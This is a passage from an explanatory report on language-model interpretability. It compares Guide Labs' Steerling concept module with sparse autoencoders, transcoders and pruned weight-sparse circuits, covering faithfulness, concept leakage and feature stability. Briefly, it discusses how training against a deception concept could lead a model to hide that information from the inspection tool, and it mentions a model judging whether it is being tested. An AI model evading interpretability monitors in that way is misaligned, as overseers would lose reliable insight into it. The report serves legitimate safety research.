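Steerling is much further from frontier models in training compute than it is from these models. It used 7.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPs, one five-hundredth of what Meta reported for its largest Llama 3.1 model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that the original GPT-4 used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, more than 250 times as much as Steerling. Most of this gap reflects Guide Labs' smaller budget, not the compute needed for interpretability, but it means the company's claim about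 frontier models is an extrapolation. Steerling's total excludes the compute for labelling 11 billion chunks of training text with concepts, a step that an ordinary model doesn't need.

### The weaker model that a dictionary describes

Post-hoc dictionary learning reduces a model's capability only when researchers replace its activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, because the reconstruction omits whatever the dictionary fails to capture.

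The best-known estimate comes from *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), in which an OpenAI team trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute when the team ran it on the SAE's reconstructions. Guide Labs' scaling exponent would put this increase in loss at about 15%, although GPT-4's own scaling curve may have a different slope.

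Newer training methods have reduced the increase in loss in smaller models. Karvonen's fine-tuning, described earlier, removes 20–50% of it. If the method worked equally well on GPT-4's SAE, which is untested, the loss in capability would be equivalent to training with 3 to 7 times less compute, rather than 10 times less.

These figures are for a dictionary at one point in the model, and replacing more of the computation degrades the model more. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model, its most likely next token stayed the same on only half of their test prompts.

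The tenfold penalty for GPT-4 and Steerling's small offset aren't directly comparable, because Steerling keeps its residual when it runs, whereas a spliced SAE discards the part of the activation that it can't reconstruct. If researchers add the SAE's error back, the model's output returns to normal. Steerling's concept module reduces capability slightly even with the residual kept, and if Guide Labs removes the residual, capability drops sharply. No published test measures both routes on the same model.

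The spliced model's drop in performance matters most to someone who wants to rely only on the parts they can explain. For example, a developer could deploy the spliced model so that no unexplained information passes the splice point. Users would then experience the full drop in performance, as they would with a strict concept bottleneck. If a monitor only reads the features while the original model runs, the model's answers don't get worse, but the drop suggests how much the monitor may be missing.

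### Paying for the dictionaries

The post-hoc route still needs compute to train the dictionaries. Google DeepMind reported that training the original Gemma Scope took about 15% of the compute used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Google trained that model on 8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOPs for the model and 6.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> for the dictionaries, which is almost as much as Guide Labs used to train all of Steerling. However, Gemma Scope includes more than 400 SAEs, and a researcher interested in one layer needs far fewer.

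A cross-layer transcoder covers a whole model, and Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one for the same Gemma model would take about 3,800 hours on an H100. Even allowing for the H100's higher speed, this is a small fraction of the 161,000 A100-hours used to pretrain Steerling. Larger dictionaries would need more compute, and storing the activations takes additional resources.

Researchers train a dictionary once per model, whereas a less efficient architecture uses extra compute every time someone runs it. For a widely used model, training dictionaries could therefore take much less compute than even a modest built-in inefficiency. But a dictionary fits only the model it was trained on. When a developer retrains or fine-tunes the model, researchers have to check whether the old dictionary still works, and may need to update or replace it. A concept module is trained along with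 the rest of the model, so developers update it as part of their normal training.

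## What does a built-in decomposition guarantee?

Developers who accept some loss of capability hope to get explanations they can trust more than ones fitted to a finished model. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs sets out five conditions that such explanations should meet. The company designed Steerling-8B around these conditions, and it made the measurements of Steerling reported below.

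### Five conditions

| Condition | What it requires | What supports it in Steerling |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The parts in the explanation belong to the computation that produces the output | The concept module sits between the transformer and the output head |
| Agreement | The explanation correctly predicts what happens to a logit when someone changes a part | The output head is linear, so contributions add up |
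| Validity | Training covered the kind of change being made | Masked words in training, and the steering phases |
| Interpretation | Each description accurately states what its part encodes | The Atlas labels and the concept loss |
| Coverage | The parts account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest | The reconstruction loss and residual dropout |

Agreement has a precise form:

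|Δ*ℓ* − Δ̂*ℓ*| ≤ ξ

Here Δ*ℓ* is the change in a logit when someone alters a part and reruns the model, and Δ̂*ℓ* is the change calculated from the explanation alone. The tolerance ξ sets how far apart the two may be. Guide Labs calls the first three conditions causal faithfulness and the last two semantic faithfulness. Concept leakage can leave an explanation causally faithful but not semantically faithful.

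The definition applies to one kind of question and one kind of change at a time, which is why Guide Labs calls it "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries". The company says it doesn't claim that a person could understand the entire model. The definition also leaves the tolerance and the minimum coverage open, so calling a model "inherently interpretable" means little without both numbers.

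### What the exact split shows

Steerling's concept module splits every logit exactly into a known part, an unknown part and a residual. The split is exact because the residual is defined as whatever the other two parts leave over. If a logit is 10, with 6 from the known part and 3 from the unknown part, the residual is 1. If someone replaced every named concept's direction with random numbers and the known part became −2, the residual would become 9 and the total would still be 10. An exact sum therefore doesn't show that a decomposition is useful. An SAE fitted to the final vector of an ordinary model also gives an exact sum if researchers keep its error term.

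The three parts always add up to the transformer's final vector, so Guide Labs could delete Steerling's module after training without changing any output. This also weakens the claim that the module is native to the model. The survey of intrinsic methods excludes probes for the same reason. The module differs from a probe mainly in how it was trained. The concept loss helped shape the transformer, and the output head learned to predict with some of the residual missing.

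The decomposition exactly predicts the effect of one kind of edit, which removes a concept's contribution inside the module. If a football concept contributes 4.5 to the logit for "goal", setting its activation to zero lowers the logit by 4.5. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* describes an edit like this. The prediction holds only if the residual keeps its value from before the edit. If the module recalculated the residual, the new value would make up for whatever the edit removed, and the logit wouldn't change.

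Knowing the exact change in one logit isn't enough to predict how the text will change. If removing the concept lowers the logit for "goal" by 4.5, "goal" becomes about 90 times less likely relative to words whose logits stay the same. But if the concept had added 4.5 to every word's logit, removing it would leave all the probabilities unchanged, even though the explanation would list it as a large contributor. Also, once an edit changes one token, the model uses the new token when it fills in the others, and the decomposition doesn't predict those effects.

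The split also doesn't predict what happens when someone adds a concept's direction inside the transformer, because the later layers aren't linear. When Guide Labs tried this on the pretrained model, roughly a third of the concepts it tested never became active in the module at any strength. The steering phases were meant to fix this failure of validity. None of the four interpretability metrics that the company tracks during training compares predicted changes with observed ones.

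The largest gap, described earlier, is that the module can't show how the transformer's layers arrived at the final vector. In one of Guide Labs' examples, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the leading concepts include "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". The same concepts could appear whether the model evaluated the risks or repeated a familiar warning.

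The module offers some consistency across training runs. Two runs of the same design can produce equally accurate models that work differently inside, and explanations of the two can contradict each other. Guide Labs tries to limit this by fixing, before training starts, the list of concepts, the rule for adding contributions and the mask that represents a missing word. Explanations of different versions then use the same vocabulary, which should make the versions easier to compare. But a variable called "Risk and Danger" could still carry different information in each version.

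### How much of a prediction do the named concepts carry?

Guide Labs measures coverage with a score it calls concept contribution:

(|*k̂* · *W*<sub>*y*</sub>| + |*û* · *W*<sub>*y*</sub>|) / (|*k̂* · *W*<sub>*y*</sub>| + |*û* · *W*<sub>*y*</sub>| + |*ε* · *W*<sub>*y*</sub>|)

The three terms are the absolute values of the known, unknown and residual contributions to a logit. Steerling's average score over predictions on held-out text was 0.851 after pretraining and 0.876 after mid-training.

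The 0.876 score counts both known (named) and unknown concepts, so it isn't the share of a prediction that known concepts explain. For example, if known concepts contribute 0.2, unknown concepts 1.5 and the residual 0.3, the score is 1.7 / 2.0, or 0.85, although known concepts contribute only a tenth of the total. The technical report doesn't give separate figures for known and unknown concepts, and the text of Guide Labs' announcement also combines them, at "over 84%". Outside researchers could measure the split, because the released code includes a notebook that breaks each token's logit into the known, unknown and residual contributions.

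There is reason to suspect the unknown part matters a lot. If the known and unknown parts both matched their training targets perfectly, the residual would disappear and the score would be 1, however little the named concepts contributed. When Guide Labs changed only the unknown part, the score was about 0.80 with that part restricted to 256 directions and 0.90 without the restriction. The match between the named concepts and the tokens they promote was the same in both versions.

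In an earlier description of the design, Guide Labs passed only the known and unknown parts to the output head, without a residual, which forces the score to 1. Guide Labs acknowledges in the technical report that this perfect score is "not a sign of a better decomposition".

Unknown concepts can be named later. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* interprets them by checking which tokens each concept's direction promotes, much as researchers interpret SAE features. The direction is a stored parameter, so its location is certain, but the label is post hoc and needs the same checks as any other. Part of the 0.876 therefore depends on the kind of labelling that the built-in route is supposed to make unnecessary.

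The savings example suggests how small individual contributions can be. The highest-scoring concept has a score of 0.017, and the five listed concepts add up to about 0.05. The scale of the scores isn't clear. If they are shares of the output, the five concepts make up about 5% of it, and a user would need a much longer list to account for most of the answer.

Because the score ignores signs, it can also understate the residual's effect on the logit. If the known part contributes +5, the unknown part −4.5 and the residual +0.5, the logit is 1 and half of it comes from the residual, but the score is still 9.5 / 10, or 0.95.

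A high score also doesn't show that the concepts determined which word the model produced. Suppose named concepts add 8 to the logits of both "goal" and "ball", and the residual adds 1 to "goal" only. The score is 0.89 for "goal" and 1 for "ball", but "goal" ranks higher only because of the residual. A better measure would compare the chosen word's logit with those of its closest competitors and report how much of the gap comes from named concepts. Steerling wouldn't meet Barbiero and colleagues' stricter standard, under which the concepts alone must determine the output, because two texts with identical concept activations can have different residuals and therefore different outputs.

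### Concept leakage

Even if named concepts accounted for most of the prediction, their activations could still encode information that their names don't describe. This concept leakage is a risk because the model can lower its language-modelling loss by putting any useful information into the activations.

To see how this could work in Steerling, take two similar concepts, "football" and "football matches". Suppose their directions are *s* + *g* and *s* − *g*, where *s* promotes football words and *g* promotes masculine pronouns over feminine ones. With activations of 0.6 and 0.4, the two concepts add up to

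0.6(*s* + *g*) + 0.4(*s* − *g*) = *s* + 0.2*g*

If the activations swap, the sum is *s* − 0.2*g*. The amount of football is the same, but the model now favours "she" instead of "he". An explanation would list two football concepts and omit gender. It would still exactly predict the effect of changing either activation, so nativeness and agreement hold, but interpretation fails.

Guide Labs cites a study of earlier concept models by Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) as evidence that leakage happens. The company doesn't measure leakage directly in Steerling, and the results it reports could fail to reveal it. For one of these results, the alignment score, a language model compares each concept's name with the tokens the concept's direction promotes most. Steerling averages 3.77 out of 5, but the two football concepts could score well despite leakage because most of their top tokens would be about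 football.

Guide Labs also reports that Steerling detects known concepts with an AUC of 96.2%. This is the probability that a passage with a concept scores higher for that concept than a passage without it. This result shows that the activations contain the labelled information, but they could contain other information too.

Teacher forcing is the most direct defence, because the language-modelling loss can't push extra information into labels that come from outside the model. In the trial where teacher forcing ended early, the alignment score was much lower, which supports its use. But the lower score shows only that directions matched their names less closely, which might happen without any hidden information.

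After teacher forcing ends, only the concept loss ties the activations to their labels, and it constrains individual tokens within a chunk of text fairly loosely. If one token has an activation of 0.99 for a labelled concept, the formula for the whole chunk gives at least 0.99 regardless of the other tokens' activations. Those activations are then nearly free to carry other information. The concept loss is off during the four steering phases.

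The independence loss addresses duplication rather than leakage, and it updates only the unknown part. Suppose information about gender has leaked into the football concepts and the unknown part represents gender as well. The loss then pushes the unknown part to stop representing gender but doesn't change the football concepts, so the leak remains and the mislabelled copy could become the only one.

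Preventing duplication was also difficult at full scale. Guide Labs reports that the overlap between the two parts was near zero for the first two-thirds of pretraining, then rose sharply and peaked at about 2.7 on its measure. It had seen no sign of this in its small trial runs. The company attributes the rise to heavier masking combined with less teacher forcing. This is plausible, but several schedules were changing at once, and we can't separate their effects from the timing alone.

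After mid-training, with a different masking schedule and the two-term independence loss, the overlap was 19% lower, at 1.55 instead of 1.91. It was also below the 2.19 the company had predicted from smaller models, but still well above its level for most of pretraining. When the two parts overlap, the credit for a prediction is partly arbitrary, because training could move some of the shared information from one part to the other without changing the output. The explanation would then give the named concepts more or less credit for the same answer.

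### Could the labels be readable but unimportant?

In *simulus shortform*, the LessWrong user simulus objected that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without those concepts having a causal effect on its decisions. simulus called this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", AI safety researchers' nickname for training a model on the output of the tool used to inspect it. The worry is that the model learns to produce good results on the tool, whose output then stops being informative. simulus was working from the company's announcement and wasn't certain about the loss, but the technical report confirms that Steerling is trained with a loss that matches activations to labels.

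An active concept adds its direction to the output head's input vector, so changing its activation changes the logits unless that direction has no effect on them. The objection is therefore too strong if taken literally, but the effects might be small, and the named concepts would then work much like accurate probes. The transformer could satisfy the concept loss by including enough information for the small network to recognise each label, while the unknown part and the residual determine most of the output.

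Guide Labs offers some evidence against this. When the company removed the residual from the trained model, scores on several benchmarks fell only slightly, and it concluded that the model relies mostly on concepts. This result is useful because it tests the trained model instead of relying on the way the logits add up. But the test leaves the unknown concepts in place, so it can't show that the known ones matter. A stronger test would remove the known and unknown parts separately, leaving the other two parts unchanged each time, and compare how much the predictions worsen.

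Steering gives some direct evidence that a named direction can influence the text, but the model had extra training to respond to steering. A concept could therefore work well for steering even if the model doesn't normally rely on it.

Training on the inspection tool would become a more serious worry if developers rewarded or penalised particular concepts. In pretraining, the labels describe the text, so a model isn't rewarded for hiding that a passage is about fraud. Guide Labs suggests that later training could reward a model based on which concepts it uses to make decisions. If a developer penalised a concept for deception, the concept's activation could fall because the model deceived less, or because it carried the same information in the unknown part or the residual.

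### Can pruning create a circuit?

Weight-sparse models don't have this problem with labels, because their training doesn't use any. Researchers interpret the same neurons and connections that the model computes with, and no residual bypasses them. But to explain how the model does a task, they usually prune away most of it and study the small circuit that remains, which may not work the way the full model does.

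In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program published a replication of the OpenAI team's work on weight-sparse transformers. It used three new language tasks and small models trained on simple stories. One task was to complete a phrase such as "when Rita went home," with "he" or "she". The main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss, replicated on two tasks. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and by a narrower margin.

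The researcher then ran the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, but a method meant to reveal what a model does should not have found even a 30-node circuit for something the model had no reason to learn. Earlier studies had found that similar methods could get good results on vision tasks even from networks with random weights.

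Pruning can do this because removing a node also changes what the remaining nodes receive. With thousands of nodes available, the optimiser can search for a set whose removal happens to push the output in the right direction. In terms of the five conditions, every node in the circuit is native to the model, but the model was never trained with almost all the other nodes fixed at once.

Several nodes changed roles after pruning. One was positive for male names in the full model and negative for female names in the circuit. Another distinguished questions from other sentences only in the circuit. In the pronoun task, the full model used an attention head that focused on the name. Pruning removed the parts that direct this head's attention, so in the circuit it attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining nodes were active almost only on names, but someone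 who studied only the circuit would miss how the full model finds the name.

The clearest failure came from a task in which a pronoun has to match the first of two people. The researcher pruned the model using only prompts in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The second method always gives the wrong answer when both people have the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on the mixed prompts and 0.81 on the same-gender ones, so it must mostly have used the first name. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on the same-gender prompts. Circuits that scored equally well on the original task therefore made opposite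 predictions on new inputs.

Part of the problem may be a step that rescales the activations before the output. Suppose the full model's final vector has a length of 10 and a component of 2 towards the right answer. Rescaling the vector to length 1 reduces that component to 0.2. If pruning leaves a vector of length 1 with a component of 0.5, rescaling leaves it at 0.5, so the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, even though pruning removed three-quarters of the original component. Holding the rescaling at the full model's values produced much larger circuits, which generalised better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one.

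The replication's author stresses that these results point to a problem with the pruning method and don't show whether weight-sparse training is promising. One important difference from the original is that the replication set pruned nodes to zero, whereas the OpenAI team usually set them to their average values. The author chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. Using averages would have taken about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun.

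This criticism applies less to the OpenAI team's bracket circuit, because the unpruned model also made the error that the circuit predicted on long lists. Another way to check a circuit would be to remove many random subsets of the nodes outside it, or subsets chosen to make it fail, instead of always removing all of them. A circuit that works only when one particular set of nodes is removed should then fail.

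## How faithful are features extracted after training?

When researchers prune a weight-sparse model, they are at least left with some of its own neurons and weights. SAE and transcoder features belong to a separate network, so researchers also need evidence that the original model uses similar features.

### What the training objective leaves out

An SAE's training loss depends on the activations, their reconstruction and a measure of sparsity, but not on what the model does with the activations afterwards. Suppose two models had identical activations at layer 10 but different weights in every later layer. The same training run would produce the same SAE for both, even if a certain direction affected one model's next-word predictions and not the other's. A transcoder's loss depends on what one MLP outputs, but the transcoder can match that output without computing it the same way.

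*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* narrows this gap by training the sparse autoencoder to preserve the model's final predictions. A feature with no effect on the output does little to help meet that objective. But different dictionaries can preserve the same predictions, so the method doesn't identify which one matches the model's computation.

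Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four questions in their survey: whether an SAE recovers the right structure, whether its labels predict anything, whether an explanation identifies computations the model uses, and whether the features help with a task. They stress that a yes to one doesn't imply a yes to another. Faithfulness therefore has to be tested case by case.

### Do the same features come back?

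If SAEs found a model's true features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random seed that sets an SAE's initial weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees).

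SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features between training runs, while SAEs with 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features still had convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 on a detection test. A single training run can therefore miss features that people would find meaningful. This is a serious problem for anyone who needs a complete list of a model's features, for example to check that the model never lies.

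Public dictionaries can hide this problem. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's team that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so similarities between its dictionaries may partly reflect that shared seed.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs contained a similar decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, partly because the dictionaries were smaller (16,384 features) and the encoder directions didn't have to match. Stability also depended on how the SAE enforced sparsity. The table includes HierarchicalTopK, a version of TopK that trains one dictionary to work at several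 values of *K*.

| Sparsity rule | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 88% | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

The L1 rule gives the most stable features but the worst reconstruction. Training a TopK SAE for longer improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of its features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

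Unstable features can still reflect real structure in a model's activations. Suppose a model represents a family of related properties in a plane in its activation space. One SAE might cover the plane with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can reconstruct any vector in the plane with at most two active features. But the closest directions in the two sets are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of the features match.

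Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable features of different SAEs occupied much the same region of the activation space, and that region had fewer effective dimensions than the one occupied by the stable features. They also built artificial data in which 80 true features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in one plane. SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the proposed cause can produce unstable features, but it doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

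The unstable features also had little effect on the model. The team tested this by removing random sets of features and replacing the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Unstable features were active on fewer tokens (0.18% compared with 0.44%), and their labels more often described word fragments, capitals or punctuation. These results are reassuring for someone who wants to explain typical behaviour, but less so for someone looking for a rare, dangerous behaviour, because a feature can have little effect on average and still matter in the few cases where it is active.

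Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activation space, not a list of the features the model uses. This seems a reasonable defence for exploratory work. Two dictionaries can divide the space differently and both be useful, provided nobody treats a feature's absence from one as proof that the model lacks it. Researchers can also combine dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from the features that recurred most often across several runs, and after brief further training these reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE.

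Features can be stable across runs without being faithful, because a sparsity rule that favours the wrong features may produce the same wrong ones every time. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose testing whether features that match across seeds also have the same effect when researchers change them, which would be more informative than comparing directions alone.

### Tests with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that researchers can compute an SAE's true quality only on synthetic data, where they choose the features themselves.

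Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 random directions, with an average of 20 directions active in each vector. They gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When every direction was equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, found three of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of the directions.

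In real text, some properties are far more common than others. The team therefore ran a second test in which some directions were active about once in 16 vectors and others about once in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions and the other three designs found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

This is strong evidence that good reconstruction doesn't imply correct features, but the recovery rates may not apply to real models. The synthetic features were independent of each other, which Korznikov and colleagues say should make the task easier than it is in practice. But the data was also unusually crowded, with 20 features active in 100 dimensions, compared with 80 to 320 in 2,304 dimensions for the team's own Gemma 2 SAEs. TopK also succeeded with *K* set to the true average number of active features, which nobody knows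 for a real model.

### Comparing SAEs with partly random ones

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether, on real activations, fully trained SAEs perform better than SAEs whose training was restricted. In one baseline, they fixed every decoder direction at its random starting value. In another, they fixed the encoder directions, so chance largely determined which text activated each feature. In a third, "soft-frozen" baseline, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

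With about 160 active features, a fully trained JumpReLU SAE on Gemma 2 2B explained 85% of the variance. The soft-frozen version explained 79%, the version with a fixed encoder 60%, and the version with a fixed decoder 58%. Labels for the soft-frozen BatchTopK features could be used to predict which passages activate those features with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for fully trained features.

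The team also tested whether editing features can change one fact without changing others. An optimiser learns which feature strengths to copy from one word to another. Copying the right ones from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. A fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored about 0.72 to 0.74, and the soft-frozen version scored up to 0.78. The version with a fixed encoder scored about 0.63, and the version with a fixed decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62.

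The soft-frozen baseline is only partly random. Its rule allows a direction to combine 0.8 of its random start with 0.6 of a perpendicular direction learned in training, so it can have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction. Its encoder can also learn. The completely fixed versions did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing, which suggests that ordinary SAEs do learn something that matters.

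Soft-frozen SAEs score nearly as well as trained ones, even though their features have to stay close to random directions and would often fail the 0.7 threshold for matching a true feature. A high score on these tests is therefore not evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their study as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs themselves. They didn't test transcoders.

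Stability may be a better test than label scores of whether features reflect what a model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Labels for the resulting features could still score highly, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

### Splitting and absorption

Some errors come from how a dictionary divides a property that the model does represent. One is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a general feature with several specific ones. In a dictionary with 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text. In a dictionary with 4,096 features, they found three, which responded to different kinds of base64 text.

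Feature splitting makes it unclear how many features a model has, since the number depends on the size of the dictionary. It can also make the results of an intervention misleading. If a researcher removes one of three features that together represent a property, the model can still use the other two, and the property will seem less important than it is.

Absorption can also make the results of an intervention misleading. In the earlier example, the "lion" feature itself encodes the initial L, so removing the general "begins with L" feature has no effect on "lion", and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the first letter there. Removing the "lion" feature would remove too much, because it would delete information about the animal as well as the first letter.

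Paulo and colleagues found that transcoders are no better than sparse autoencoders on absorption. Their measurements were noisy, but the result makes sense because both methods use the same kind of sparsity rule. Absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause of seed dependence, since Paulo and Belrose note that absorption gets worse with longer training while the overlap between seeds improves.

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to reduce such errors by ordering the features and training nested groups of increasing size, each of which must reconstruct the activation on its own. A small first group might have room for "begins with L" but not for "lion", so the general feature would have to be active on "lion" too. Paulo and colleagues suggest that this design could help both SAEs and transcoders. However, the Matryoshka SAE was one of the three designs that recovered only 7–9% of the features in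 Korznikov and colleagues' more realistic test, so it doesn't solve the general problem of finding features. It found slightly more of the moderately common features but missed some of the most common ones.

### What is in the reconstruction error?

Researchers usually report the size of the residual and can leave it in place when they edit a feature. But its size doesn't show what it contains. If it were random noise, they could mostly ignore it.

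The reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) appears to have structure. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error. Larger SAEs also mostly had high error on the same text as smaller ones. The part of the error that was not linearly predictable seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features, but it still accounted for a proportional share of the damage to the model's predictions when SAE reconstructions replaced the original activations. Enlarging the dictionary may therefore remove only some of the error.

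The synthetic tests suggest that the residual includes rare features. If an SAE never learns a direction, the model's activity along that direction ends up in the residual or in features for something else. Unusual text can cause the same problem, as when scrambled spelling kept researchers from tracing why a model refused a request. A small average residual is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary covers the rare inputs that safety researchers worry about.

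### How accurate are replacement models?

Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement model achieved a 50% match with the original. Smaller dictionaries and single-layer transcoders did worse. A closer match is difficult partly because the transcoder learned from the original model's activations, but in the replacement model its later features receive activations already changed by its earlier errors.

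Error nodes guarantee that the replacement model matches the original on one prompt, so that match isn't evidence of faithfulness. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to approximating a curve near a single point, where the approximation agrees with the curve but may diverge from it farther away. Faithfulness depends on whether both models respond the same way when researchers make the same change to each.

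The published case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku come from the roughly one quarter of prompts for which researchers found a satisfying explanation, so they show the method at its best and don't measure how often it works.

Generalising from a graph is also hard because each graph describes one prompt. Researchers could look instead at the fixed connections between features, which apply to every prompt. But because millions of features share the residual stream, two features that are never active together can have a strong connection that never affects the output. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this interference by giving more weight to connections between features that are active together. Many more of the strongest connections then make sense, but the ranking depends heavily on those activity statistics as well as on the model's weights.

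### What interventions can confirm

To check a graph, Ameisen and colleagues change a group of features in the original model and see whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. They usually reverse the features' strengths instead of setting them to zero. In one test, the model had to complete the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Reversing the features for "Digital" weakened later features that promote "DA", as the graph predicted.

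An arithmetic test gave a more mixed result. The graph for 36 + 59 had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude 3.5 Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, which supports the idea of separate paths, and the new last digit matches that of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that would be expected from 6 + 6.

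Ameisen and colleagues describe the results as generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations. Their method somewhat favoured the graphs. In the acronym tests, for each edit they chose the range of layers that most reduced the correct answer's logit. Reversing a feature is also a larger change than removing it, and can put the model in a state that ordinary text would never produce.

Liu and Deng tested the removal of many more features, 100 per layer, each with a matched control. They chose features that seemed to promote a coherent group of tokens. Removing one typically changed the logit of its main token by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. This confirms that many SAE features affect the output in the way their directions suggest. But only about a quarter of the features in the Gemma 2 models passed the filter for coherent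 tokens. And because the chosen features' directions point towards particular tokens, removing them should change those tokens' logits unless later layers cancel the effect.

Even a successful intervention can lead to the wrong explanation of a model's behavior. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which an edit changed the answer through a route the model hadn't been using.

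Suppose a layer holds three numbers and the model's output is the sum of the last two. Prompt A gives (2, 0, 1), for an output of 1, and prompt B gives (0, 0, 0), for an output of 0. A researcher suspects that the direction (1, 1, 0) causes the difference, and copies prompt A's component along it into prompt B. The numbers for B become (1, 1, 0) and its output rises to 1. This appears to support the researcher's hypothesis, but the edit raised the output by changing the second number, which was zero on both prompts. The original difference in output came from the third number, which the edit left unchanged.

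Removing a feature can also make it look unused when the model normally uses it. This can happen if the model computes the same thing in two places and the feature is removed from only one.

Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore count it as moderate evidence for a mechanism when a targeted edit has the predicted effect. For stronger evidence, they look for tests that control for reconstruction error and rule out other routes to the same effect. Such work is still uncommon. By the survey's coding, at most 12 of the 138 studies trace how features depend on one another, while at least 55 use features to edit a model or build a system.

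### The right output by the wrong mechanism

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model to show that training rewards cross-layer transcoders for misdescribing a computation. Suppose that one MLP maps Dallas to Texas and a later one maps Texas to Austin. A faithful transcoder would use a Dallas feature at the earlier layer and a Texas feature at the later one. But a cross-layer feature can write to later layers as well as its own, so the Dallas feature could supply "Texas" at the earlier layer and "Austin" at the later one, without any Texas feature. The transcoder would then match both MLPs' outputs exactly with one active feature instead of two.

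The sparsity penalty favours this shortcut. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty levels off as a feature gets stronger, so it roughly counts active features, and writing to an extra layer adds little to it. The shortcut needs a separate feature for every city, but the loss penalises only active features, not the total number in the dictionary.

An attribution graph based on the shortcut would show Dallas leading straight to Austin. Researchers could detect the mistake by replacing Texas with another state in the original model. The earlier test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which swapped Texas features for California ones, suggests that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step. But Haiku's graph also contains a more direct path, and the test doesn't show whether that path is a second route in the model or an artefact of the transcoder.

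Checks like this also depend on someone suspecting the missing step. In the Dallas example, the state is an obvious thing to test. But if a shortcut removed an unexpected step from the graph, such as a judgement about whether the user was testing the model, researchers would have no reason to look for it. Single-layer transcoders can't skip layers because each one writes only to its own MLP's output, but their graphs have longer chains.

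## How well does each route perform in practical safety tasks?

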